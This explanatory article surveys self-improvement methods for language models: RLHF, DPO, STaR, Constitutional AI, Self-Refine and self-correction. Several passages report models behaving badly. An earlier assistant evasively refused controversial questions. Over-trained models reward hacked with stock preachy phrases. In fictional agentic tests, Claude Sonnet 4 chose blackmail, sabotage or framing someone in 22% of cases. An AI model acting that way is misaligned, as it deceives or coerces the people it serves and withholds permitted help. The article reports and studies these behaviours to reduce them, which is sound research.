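# Self-improvement in language models: self-critique, self-instruction, self-debugging and self-reward

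## What self-improvement means for a language model

In research on language models, self-improvement means using a model's evaluation of its own output to improve an answer or to create new training data for the same model. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text, and it writes by sampling from those probabilities one token at a time. Because sampling is random, the model can give many different answers to the same question, some right and some wrong. Much of the research concerns whether the model can distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones, and where it would have learned to distinguish them.

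### How people train a language model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers take a network with random weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and adjust them over trillions of tokens of text so that the network assigns a higher probability to each token that came next. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out that this objective treats all tokens alike, regardless of quality. The resulting model continues text well but has no particular tendency to give the answer a person would prefer.

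All training after pretraining is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the pretrained model to reproduce chosen example answers. The mathematics is the same as in pretraining, and human judgement enters through the choice of examples.

Good examples take a long time to write, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better. Two answers to one prompt, with one marked as better, form a preference pair. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built OpenAI's InstructGPT on such pairs. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the fine-tuning stage (about 13,000 prompts) and then, for a set of 33,000 prompts, ranked between four and nine of the model's answers at a time. From the rankings the team trained a reward model, a network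 that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number $r$. The usual assumption is that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

so a lead of two points corresponds to a preference for A about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then adjusts the language model until its answers score higher. A penalty keeps it close to the fine-tuned version, because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it has seen; far from them, the model can raise its score without doing the task any better, which is reward hacking. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If an AI model supplies the preference labels, it becomes RLAIF.

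In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO, which trains a model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. For each pair, DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with the largest adjustments on pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The increase in an answer's probability over its starting value serves as the reward. DPO is convenient for self-improvement because anything that can label pairs, including the model itself, can supply its data.

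In mathematics and programming, an outside check can replace opinion in scoring a model's answers. The check may be an answer key, a unit test (a small program that tests another program) or a proof checker, and the reward it computes is called a verifiable reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open post-training recipe, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a procedure that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. People still write most of the problems, answer keys and tests.

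### Why look for a substitute for human judgement

Each stage of post-training relies on human input. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for reducing that reliance. First, expert labels are expensive, and their supply grows slowly. Second, when a model's work approaches or exceeds the ability of its labelers, their feedback may no longer be very informative. Even on ordinary prompts, InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

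If the goal is to save money, a model's judgement only has to come close to a human labeler's at a lower price, which researchers can check by comparing the two. To surpass the labelers, the model has to be right where they are wrong. Comparison with human labels can't establish this, so researchers need other evidence of quality.

### Pass@k: how much a good judge could gain

How much there is to win by choosing well among a model's answers is something one can measure. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n answers per problem, counting the c correct ones, and computing

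$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the share of k-sized draws that contain no correct answer. Suppose that 2 of 10 samples are correct. Then pass@1 is 0.2. Of the 252 ways to pick five samples, 56 miss both correct ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, on 164 hand-written programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100 samples per problem. On one of their example problems, a single sample had a 0.5% chance of passing, so 100 samples had about a 39% chance of including at least one that passed.

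But pass@k assumes an oracle that picks out the correct sample, here the unit tests. Codex-S, a further-trained version of Codex, solved 37.7% of the problems with a single sample and 77.5% when the tests chose among 100. When the researchers instead chose the sample with the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%. Selecting by the model's own confidence therefore gained about 7 of the 40 points gained by selecting with the tests. This is a crude way to judge samples, since it involves no reasoning about the program, and the model is from 2021, but a better judge would have to close the remaining 33-point gap to match the tests.

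Pass@k also flatters a model wherever guessing works. Ten blind guesses at a five-option question include the right option about 89% of the time.

### The loop, with and without a change of weights

Self-improvement methods share a loop of four steps. First, a model acting as the generator produces one or more answers. Second, a model acting as the judge evaluates them, though some methods use an outside check instead. Third, the procedure selects the better answers or has the generator revise a poor one. Fourth, it keeps the result. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the loop in which the model verifies its outputs, filters or reweights them accordingly, and trains on what remains.

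Methods differ most in the second step. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another survey, compares them by their filter: Constitutional AI uses written principles, other work uses a majority vote among samples, and Self-Rewarding Language Models uses the model's own scores. Some methods also widen the first step, such as Self-Instruct, in which the model writes the tasks as well as the answers.

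"Keeping the result" can mean returning the better answer or training on it. If the procedure only returns the answer, the weights don't change, and the extra sampling and judging must be repeated for every question, with no benefit from earlier ones. If the answer becomes training data, the weights change and the updated model answers later questions, but its training reflects the judge's mistakes as well as its correct choices.

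Papers use "self-improvement" for two different processes. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) uses it mainly for refining a first response, while *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses it only for training a model on data the model has curated. A result about one process need not hold for the other. For example, a model might sometimes fix its answers but still be too unreliable to supply its own training data.

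Some evidence suggests that filtering matters when a model is trained on its own output. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), training on unfiltered output could lower performance, while training on output filtered by the model's own multi-stage checks improved it in several domains. However, the same paper cites an earlier method that improved code generation by training on raw, unverified samples.

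### What "self" covers

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), a theoretical paper on sharpening, uses the term "self-improvement" most strictly. Sharpening is training that moves probability towards the answers the model already rates highest. In this paper, the self-reward, a training reward that the model computes for its own output, comes only from the base model, with no external supervision or feedback. Yang and colleagues use the term much more broadly. They allow teacher models, verifiers and reward models in the loop, and require only that it keep running without ongoing human annotation. Other usages fall between these two and differ in what judges the model's output.

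The model that provides the feedback can be the same weights in a second role, as when one model writes an answer and then grades it. It can also be an earlier copy of the model. In the sharpening paper, the base model defines the reward and stays fixed while training changes the generator. Both cases count as self-improvement under nearly any definition.

A judge built from the same base model as the generator but trained on human labels is a harder case. Ouyang and colleagues made InstructGPT's reward model from a fine-tuned GPT-3 with its last layer removed, so the judge and generator share most of their training. But the judge learned to assess quality from contractors' rankings. In a cross-validation test, such reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group 69.6% of the time, not far below the rate at which contractors agreed with each other. A loop that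 uses this kind of judge can run without people, but it still depends on the human rankings collected beforehand.

The judge can also be a different model. Its verdicts are then an outside signal, meaning information about quality that does not come from the model being improved. Human labels, answer keys and test results are also outside signals.

Even the strict usage does not exclude all human judgement. The sharpening paper allows the base model to have already gone through supervised fine-tuning or RLHF. "No external feedback" applies only inside the loop, and a judge trained with RLHF still reflects its labelers' preferences.

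### STaR, a borderline case

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) claimed that *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner) was the first technique by which a pretrained language model iteratively improves itself. They started with GPT-J (a model with six billion parameters), a large set of questions with answers, and about ten worked examples that spell out the reasoning, or rationale, behind an answer.

1. With the worked examples in its prompt, the model writes a rationale and an answer for each question.
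2. A program compares the answers with the key and throws out every rationale that ended in a wrong one.
3. For the questions it missed, the model sees the correct answer as a hint and writes a rationale that leads there. If it arrives, the rationale joins the training data without the hint.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original GPT-J, rather than the latest version, on everything kept. The new model writes the next round's rationales.

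The hints are there because the loop otherwise stalls: a question the model never gets right yields no training data.

On CommonsenseQA, which has five-option questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in its prompt, 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone, and 72.5% with STaR. The STaR score was close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 thirty times its size. On GSM8K, which has grade-school math word problems, GPT-J scored 5.8% after fine-tuning on answers alone and 10.7% with STaR, a large relative gain that still left almost nine in ten problems unsolved.

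In STaR, people supplied the questions, the answer key and ten rationales. The model wrote all the other reasoning, and the key determined whether its answers were correct. Zelikman and colleagues note that the procedure approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise, which is effectively a verifiable reward. STaR passes the permissive test, because nobody has to step in between rounds, but fails the strict one. It is good evidence that a model can learn from its own text once something else has sorted that text, but it didn't test whether the model could do the sorting itself.

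The answer key is also limited because it checks only the final answer. With five options, a random guess is right a fifth of the time, and the reasoning before a correct guess goes into the training set even if it is bad. Zelikman and colleagues found rationales that merely asserted that the correct option had the property in question, without arguing for it. Sampling with more randomness made lucky answers more common, and on arithmetic the written working became nonsense. The method also needs a model that already performs above chance. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not start improving even on addition.

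They also suggested dropping the answer key and treating the majority answer among the model's own samples as correct, which would replace the outside signal with a self-reward.

### Neighbouring ideas, and how the field divides the subject

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, so the improvement comes from the teacher model. AI systems that do AI research change the whole process of making models, and in the extreme case they design and train their successors. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) distinguishes such open-ended loops from bounded self-refinement.

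In their survey, Yang and colleagues divide the field by the stage of development that the model takes over. In data acquisition, the model gathers or writes raw material, and in data selection it decides what is worth learning from. Model optimization uses the selected data to update the weights. Inference refinement improves the answer without changing the weights. A fifth part, autonomous evaluation, tracks whether the whole system is getting better. Yang and colleagues think fixed benchmarks go out of date too quickly to do this.

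*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) further divides the judging into rubric feedback and consistency feedback. In rubric feedback, a model assesses an answer against stated criteria. Consistency feedback compares the model's samples with one another, without having the model evaluate any of them.

The five stages sort methods by the work the model does, not by the source of the knowledge it learns. Yang and colleagues, for instance, list both Self-Instruct and Phi-1 under data acquisition, although Phi-1 is a case of distillation, since this small Microsoft model learned partly from programming lessons written by GPT-3.5.

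## Critique and revision under written principles

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers under a short list of written principles, then learns from the rewrites and from an AI model's comparisons between answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed it to make an assistant less harmful without human labels marking which answers were harmful (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). Harmlessness has no answer key like the one STaR used to sort its rationales, so a model has to interpret the written principles, which the paper calls a constitution, instead.

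Anthropic's previous assistant learned from human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and it became evasive because crowdworkers (paid online raters) had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. It often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. A developer can change the standard for a good answer by editing a few sentences of a constitution, whereas RLHF requires collecting new labels, typically tens of thousands of them.

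### From a harmful answer to a training example

The first phase starts with an assistant that Bai and colleagues had trained with RLHF only for helpfulness, so it usually gives harmful answers to harmful requests. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends a nonexistent app called VeryEasyHack.

1. A fixed instruction asks the model to identify ways in which its reply was harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law.
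2. Another fixed instruction asks it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content. The model now advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.
3. The researchers discard the original reply, the critique and both instructions, and join the user's question directly to the revised reply.

The deletion in step 3 makes the result useful for training. The model gave the better reply only when instructed to, and fine-tuning on the shortened exchange teaches a model to give that reply without the instruction.

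Because the shortened exchange has the same format as the original, the researchers could run the procedure on it again. They ran it four times per prompt, each time with one of 16 principles drawn at random. Each principle consists of a critique instruction and a matching revision instruction. Many of the principles cover harm in general. Others cover gender bias, crime or suitability for young children, and one is about whether the reply is what a sensitive friend or therapist might say. The model sometimes wrote a critique where a revision belonged, so the researchers added worked examples of both to the prompt.

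The harmful prompts came from red teaming, in which people try to bait a model into harmful output. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of them, and a pretrained model generated another 140,335 from examples. With four revisions each, the 182,831 prompts yielded about 731,000 revised answers. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions and, to preserve helpfulness, on the helpful assistant's ordinary answers to 135,296 human-written helpfulness prompts. The helpful assistant, which wrote the critiques, was therefore closely related to the model trained on the revisions, though the two had different weights.

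The researchers measured the effect of revision by scoring answers with preference models (their name for reward models) trained only on human labels. Harmlessness scores rose with each of the four revisions, and helpfulness scores fell, though the researchers warn that high scores are less reliable. When they inspected the answers, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and that later ones made less obvious improvements. Using more principles did not raise the harmlessness scores, but the researchers kept all 16 to get more varied answers.

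### What the critique contributes

Bai and colleagues also tried skipping the critique and asking for a revision directly. For small models, revisions that followed a critique scored higher on harmlessness. For large models, they report no noticeable difference in the main text, but in a figure caption they describe revisions with critiques as always slightly better. When they read samples from their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, they found some reasonable criticism but also much that was inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original responses.

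One sample, about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, shows how loosely critiques and revisions can be connected. The first revision drops the advice on stealing and suggests food banks. The second critique describes that reply as perfect, but the model still rewrites it slightly. The third critique faults the reply for not mentioning that theft is illegal, which it already does. The fourth apparently follows the principle about young children, since it says that talk of illegality may be too intense for them, and the final revision doesn't mention the law.

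If a large model can revise just as well without a critique, it probably doesn't use the critique to find the problem. The revision instruction already specifies what to remove, and it draws on what the model learned in pretraining about how to respond well to someone planning a theft. Critiques may have helped small models by spelling out the specifics first, though the experiment doesn't test why they helped. Correcting a faulty calculation is harder because the model must find an error instead of applying a given standard.

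Bai and colleagues kept the critiques for their main results because critiques may make the model's reasoning more transparent and may help it find subtle harms. The first reason is weak if the critiques are often inaccurate, since a false account of what was wrong with an answer is a poor guide to why the model changed it. Whether critiques help with subtle harms remains an open question. Theft and wifi hacking are easy cases, and the ablation (an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed) results give overall scores without separating out prompts where the harm is hard to see. The researchers also compared only the revisions, not models trained on revisions written with and without critiques, so we don't know whether a small difference in the data would grow or vanish in training.

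Later work on small models suggests that a bad critique can do damage. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested one round of critique and revision, without training, on four models with seven to nine billion parameters. They first removed each model's tendency to refuse by suppressing one direction in its internal activations, so that existing safety training would not hide the effect. On 90 harmful requests, the two models based on Meta's Llama improved most. Google's Gemma-2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 often missed the harm when writing the critique, and some critiques recommended improvements to the harmful answer. Llama 3.1 often identified the problem but kept the harmful content and added warnings.

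The models retained some knowledge of harm. After the removal of refusals, Qwen2.5 still did fairly well on multiple-choice safety questions, although its score on a test of everyday moral judgement fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It answered "no" almost every time the researchers asked whether a situation was wrong. The removal had therefore damaged some critics more than others, so architecture alone can't explain the differences between models. But the result suggests that a model can be a better judge when it chooses between options than when it writes open-ended criticism.

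The text given to the critic also matters. *Statutory AI* (2026) repeated the four rounds of critique and revision, again without training, and then tried a single round in which the critique prompt included the relevant articles of law. The share of answers rated as vulnerable, as judged by language models without human raters, fell by at least 42 percentage points with the original method and by at least 52 with the legal texts. The additional gain came from supplying more human-written text.

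### AI comparisons as a reward

Constitutional AI uses the multiple-choice format in its second phase, reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the revisions shortens this phase because it has already shifted the model's ordinary answers, and reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model produces. This phase is an early case of RLAIF, though only the harmlessness labels come from AI.

The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model then reads the prompt, both answers and a principle drawn at random from a second list of 16. One principle asks which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The feedback model doesn't have to write anything. The researchers read off the probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ that it assigns to the two options and rescale them so that they add up to one:

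$$t = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

If the feedback model gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B a probability of 0.2, the label $t$ is 0.75. A human rater who picks A would produce a label of 1. Bai and colleagues call the graded version a soft label, and found that soft labels led to much better results than hard labels of 0 and 1. They suspect this is because the feedback model was well calibrated, meaning that when it gave an answer a 75% probability of being better, that answer was better roughly 75% of the time.

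An AI model labeled one comparison per harmful prompt for harmlessness, giving 182,831 labels. The researchers combined these with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness to train a preference model, and used its score as the reward in reinforcement learning. For the reinforcement learning, they also had models write another 491,142 red-team prompts and 474,300 helpfulness prompts.

The feedback model was usually a pretrained language model with a few worked examples of labelling in its prompt. A chain-of-thought variant, in which the feedback model writes out its reasoning before choosing, used the helpful RLHF assistant instead because it reasons better in writing. Both feedback models are separate from the generator but closely related to it, so they may miss the same problems.

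Before relying on such judges, Bai and colleagues tested them on 438 pairs of answers that Anthropic researchers had written and ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Accuracy rose with model size, and chain of thought improved it further in the larger models. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would compete with preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The test counted a judgment as correct when it matched the human ranking, so it supports AI labels only as a cheaper substitute for human ones.

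### How crowdworkers rated the result

Crowdworkers talked to pairs of models and picked the better response at each turn. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, in which the gap between two models' scores predicts how often people will prefer one model's response to the other's.

After the supervised phase alone, the constitutional model was less helpful than both RLHF assistants. It was more harmless than the one trained only for helpfulness, but less harmless than the one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. After reinforcement learning, the constitutional models were significantly more harmless than both RLHF assistants, without a great loss of helpfulness, and they were almost never evasive. Using chain of thought in the feedback model made the trained assistant slightly more harmless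 and slightly less helpful.

The comparison with RLHF isn't quite fair, because the raters' instructions had changed. In this test, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The RLHF assistant had been trained on labels from an earlier period, when crowdworkers were told simply to choose the more harmless answer. Its harmlessness score even declined late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. The constitutional method is still useful, because it met the new standard without new human labels for harmlessness. But the experiment doesn't show whether AI labels would also beat human labels collected under the new instructions.

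A second measure avoids some of this difficulty. In earlier red-teaming work, crowdworkers had rated from 0 to 4 how successfully they made a model say something harmful, and the researchers trained a model to predict those ratings. On 64 held-out prompts, predicted harm fell during training for the constitutional models and for the RLHF assistant trained on both kinds of label, but rose for the helpful-only assistant. Different raters may have used the scale differently.

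### Over-training

Too much reinforcement learning made the constitutional models worse in ways the reward did not reflect. They could be overly harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, and they added stock phrases to most answers on sensitive subjects. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, the model firmly said no, then assured the user that they were valued and worthy. This is reward hacking, since the preference model presumably gave high scores to warm and disapproving language even where it added nothing.

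Bai and colleagues tried several remedies and judged most of them by reading samples. They rewrote some principles to discourage preachy, accusatory or over-reactive answers. They also used all 16 principles when labelling, which made the preference model more robust than using a single principle did.

Another remedy concerned the labels in the chain-of-thought variant. Once a judge has written out an argument for option A, it assigns A a probability close to 1, however narrow the difference was. The researchers therefore clamped the labels, moving any value above 0.6 down to 0.6 and any value below 0.4 up to 0.4. The preference formula from the previous section gives an idea of the effect. To fit a label $t$ exactly, a preference model has to separate the two scores by

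$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

A label of 0.99 requires a gap of about 4.6 points between the two answers' scores, while a label clamped to 0.6 requires only 0.4. The judge still determines which answer gets the higher score, but clamping keeps a small improvement from getting a large reward. Without clamping, the trained models learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting labels to between 0.2 and 0.8 helped a little, and limiting them to between 0.4 and 0.6 helped more.

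A small model can pick up stock phrases as early as the supervised phase. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the method on Llama 3-8B using Anthropic's published principles, but with DPO instead of reinforcement learning with a reward model. On a set of harmful requests, the rate of successful attacks fell from 71% to 42%. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, fell from 6.05 to 5.46, with most of the loss in the second turn. Some answers ended with the model wishing the user a great day over and over.

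Zhang traced the loops to repeated emojis in the revisions used as training data. If that is correct, the model learned a quirk of its own writing along with the safer behaviour, because nothing in the pipeline filtered it out. Zhang suggests cleaning the revisions first but did not test this. The paper also concludes that self-improvement emerges only in bigger models, but supporting this would require results from more than one model size. The replication is only partly self-improvement. Llama 3-8B wrote the answers, critiques and revisions, but it had first learned to follow instructions from GPT-4's answers, and GPT-4o chose between the answers in the second phase.

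### What people still supplied

The paper describes its list of principles as the only human oversight, which is true for labelling harm, but the full method involves a good deal more human work.

| Part of the method | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 16 for critique and revision, 16 for comparisons | None |
| Worked examples | Critiques, revisions and labelled comparisons, some with reasoning | None |
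| Red-team prompts, supervised phase | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Helpfulness prompts, supervised phase | 135,296 | None |
| Answers, critiques and revisions | None | All |
| Harmlessness comparisons | None | 182,831 |
| Helpfulness comparisons | 135,296 | None |

Humans labeled about 43% of the 318,127 comparisons used to train the final reward model. The helpful assistant that wrote the critiques and revisions had also been trained on human labels. Bai and colleagues expected that a pretrained model with extensive prompting could learn to be helpful without such labels, but they left that for later work.

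It was people who also noticed the over-training and adjusted the principles and label limits in response. The AI judge could not have flagged flaws that its own labels were rewarding. The principles are short because they rely on words like "harmful" and "wise", whose meaning the model has to learn from human writing. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and think a larger group of stakeholders should refine them.

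Other developers have since written their own principles. The developers of Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI Initiative, aligned it with principles based on Swiss constitutional values, according to the 2026 paper *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*.

### Anthropic's current constitution as a training tool

Anthropic has trained its Claude models with versions of Constitutional AI since 2023, at first using a list of standalone principles. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) dates the list's replacement to 21 January 2026. The new document, which now guides the training of future models, explains the reasons behind the behaviour Anthropic wants. It generally favours judgement over strict rules, apart from a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping with a bioweapons attack. According to the acknowledgements in Anthropic's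 *Claude’s Constitution*, Amanda Askell wrote most of the text, and several Claude models gave feedback on drafts and in many cases supplied first-draft passages.

Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. The responses and rankings correspond to the two phases of the 2022 method. Claude also writes material that teaches a model what the constitution contains, which the 2022 method did not include. Anthropic kept using human feedback after 2022. Its *Teaching Claude why* describes the vast majority of the alignment training at the time of Claude 4 as standard chat-based RLHF data.

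The longer technical version of *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic makes some of this data. The researchers wanted to reduce what they call agentic misalignment. Their tests put a model in a fictional scenario where it acts on its own and can reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this in 22% of cases.

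They first generated scenarios much like the test, sampled the model's responses, and used a language-model judge to keep about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had behaved well. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15%. They then added instructions about ethics and transparency while sampling the responses, and removed them before training, much as the 2022 method discards its critique and revision requests. The best set of instructions brought the rate down to about 3%. Both datasets showed good behaviour, but responses in the second more often included explicit reasoning about why it was right. This suggests that filtering a model's ordinary answers can miss reasoning that the same model will produce when instructed.

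The best dataset, "difficult advice", used different scenarios, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Claude derives the scenarios from parts of the constitution, drafts and improves the user's prompt, and writes an answer, with an instruction to follow the constitution. A new instance of Claude then reads the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit that section better. About 3 million tokens of this data produced the same improvement as a dataset 28 times larger that imitated the test.

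The ablation of this pipeline is the clearest recent evidence on the value of revision. When the researchers left out the final rewrite, the misalignment rate after training was 19%, only slightly below the 22% at the start. They credit the rewrite with a 19-fold reduction, which implies a rate of about 1% for the full pipeline. The exact multiple is uncertain because a rate of 2% would halve it, and the difference between 1% and 2% is within the error bars. Leaving out the improvement of the prompts gave 2%. The drop from 19% to roughly 1 or 2% is still large. The instructions for the first answer already included the constitution's values, so a second pass with the specific section in view added something that the general instruction had not.

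Claude Sonnet 4 was the generator, the reviser and the model being trained in these experiments, so they are closer to self-improvement than the 2022 paper. The reviser rewrites responses without writing a separate critique, so the gain is stronger evidence for revision against a human-directed standard than for self-criticism.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on Claude-written documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate on one test from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, models that were better aligned at the start of reinforcement learning remained better aligned than the others throughout. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, mostly small and mid-sized ones. The researchers do not regard the methods as a substitute for well-designed rewards, or expect them to stop a model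 from learning to reward hack in training environments that encourage it.

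## Correcting an answer without outside feedback

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer with no outside signal about whether the answer was right. However much criticism the model writes, it can draw only on the question, its first answer and what it learned in training. In Constitutional AI, the model also used written principles to revise its answers.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, defined the term this narrowly because earlier papers had used "self-correction" for procedures that brought in outside information. Sometimes the outside information is obvious, as when a researcher returns a program's test results or gives the model the right answer as a hint, as STaR does. Feedback from a critic with better information also counts. Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique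 Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, for example, trained a separate critic for mathematics on critiques by GPT-4o, which often had a reference solution. An answer key used only to decide when to stop is easier to overlook. If a procedure asks for a revision only after a wrong answer, the request reveals that the answer was wrong.

### Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model in three roles, without any training.

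1. The model writes a first answer.
2. It reads the answer and writes feedback. Worked examples in the prompt show feedback that points to a specific fault and proposes a concrete fix.
3. It rewrites the answer, with all earlier drafts and feedback in view.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat up to four times, or until the model's feedback is that the answer is good enough. In one example, the model writes a loop to add up the numbers from 1 to N. It then notes that the loop is slow, suggests the formula N(N+1)/2, and rewrites the answer to use it. People wrote the prompts and worked examples, and the model wrote everything else.

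The gains varied enormously by task. These are the scores for GPT-4:

| Task | First answer | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue responses | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Using 20 to 30 given concepts in a text | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Grade-school math problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |

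Dialogue, sentiment, readability and acronyms had no standard automatic measure, so people and GPT-4 judged the results. The two dialogue scores add up to 100 for every model tested, so they appear to be the percentages of comparisons that the original and refined replies each won. If so, the judges preferred the refined reply about three times in four, and the scores don't show that the share of good replies tripled.

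In mathematics, the model usually could not tell when it was wrong. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its solutions, although about a quarter of its answers were incorrect, so it must have approved at least three quarters of the incorrect ones. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain from refinement rose to more than five points. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed refinements of code and mathematics. In 61% of them the feedback proposed an unsuitable fix, and in 33% it misidentified where the error was. Only 6% failed because the model applied good feedback incorrectly.

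Part of the gain elsewhere came from the prompts. In the task with 20 to 30 concepts, the first prompt did not clearly require the model to use all of them, while the feedback prompt had it identify any that were missing. When Huang and colleagues reran this task on GPT-3.5 with the original prompts, Self-Refine raised coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the requirement into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and Self-Refine lowered it to 75.1%.

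This doesn't explain all the gains. Madaan and colleagues found that people preferred one refined output to all four unrefined ones, so the method did more than produce extra drafts. But a fair test has to give the first attempt the same instructions as the revision.

### Accuracy with and without the answer key

Huang and colleagues then tested reasoning. They asked the model a question, told it to find problems with its answer, and then told it to improve the answer based on those problems, for at most two rounds. The benchmarks were GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, which the model had to recall from memory in this test. GPT-3.5 answered the full test sets, and the other models answered 200 sampled questions from each benchmark, or 100 for HotpotQA.

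Earlier papers had reported large gains on these benchmarks, but their experiments stopped the loop as soon as the model's answer matched the answer key. Huang and colleagues tested the procedure with and without this stopping rule.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Two rounds, no key | Correction with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
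| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

When the answer key limits revision to wrong answers, accuracy can't fall. Even a model with no ability to find mistakes would improve by guessing. On CommonsenseQA, four options remain after a wrong answer, so two different random guesses include the right one half the time. Guessing this way on GPT-3.5's wrong answers would have raised its score from 75.8% to about 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached through self-correction with the key.

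When the models had no access to the correct answers, every score in the table fell. GPT-4-Turbo lost only a point or so over two rounds, while Llama-2 dropped from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K.

### Repaired and spoiled answers

A model can lower its accuracy by trying to correct its own answers, even if it repairs some mistakes. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports this result for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition mathematics problems. The model solved 263 problems (52.6%) at the first attempt. When asked to correct its solutions, it repaired 23 wrong answers but spoiled 79 right ones, which left 207 right answers (41.4%).

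In general, let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $r$ the share of wrong answers the model repairs, and $s$ the share of right answers it spoils. Then accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,s$$

so correction helps only if $r/s$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. In the example, $r$ was about 10% and $s$ was 30%. A better model faces a harder test, because it has fewer answers to repair and more to spoil. GPT-4 got 191 of its 200 GSM8K questions right at the first attempt. To break even, it had to repair wrong answers at 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. This is why the answer key made such a difference in the earlier papers, since it sets $s$ to zero.

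### Voting with the same number of samples

Correction also requires extra calls to the model, and a majority vote among independent samples is a simpler way to use them. Huang and colleagues compared such a vote with multi-agent debate, in which copies of one model read and criticise each other's answers. They ran three copies of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

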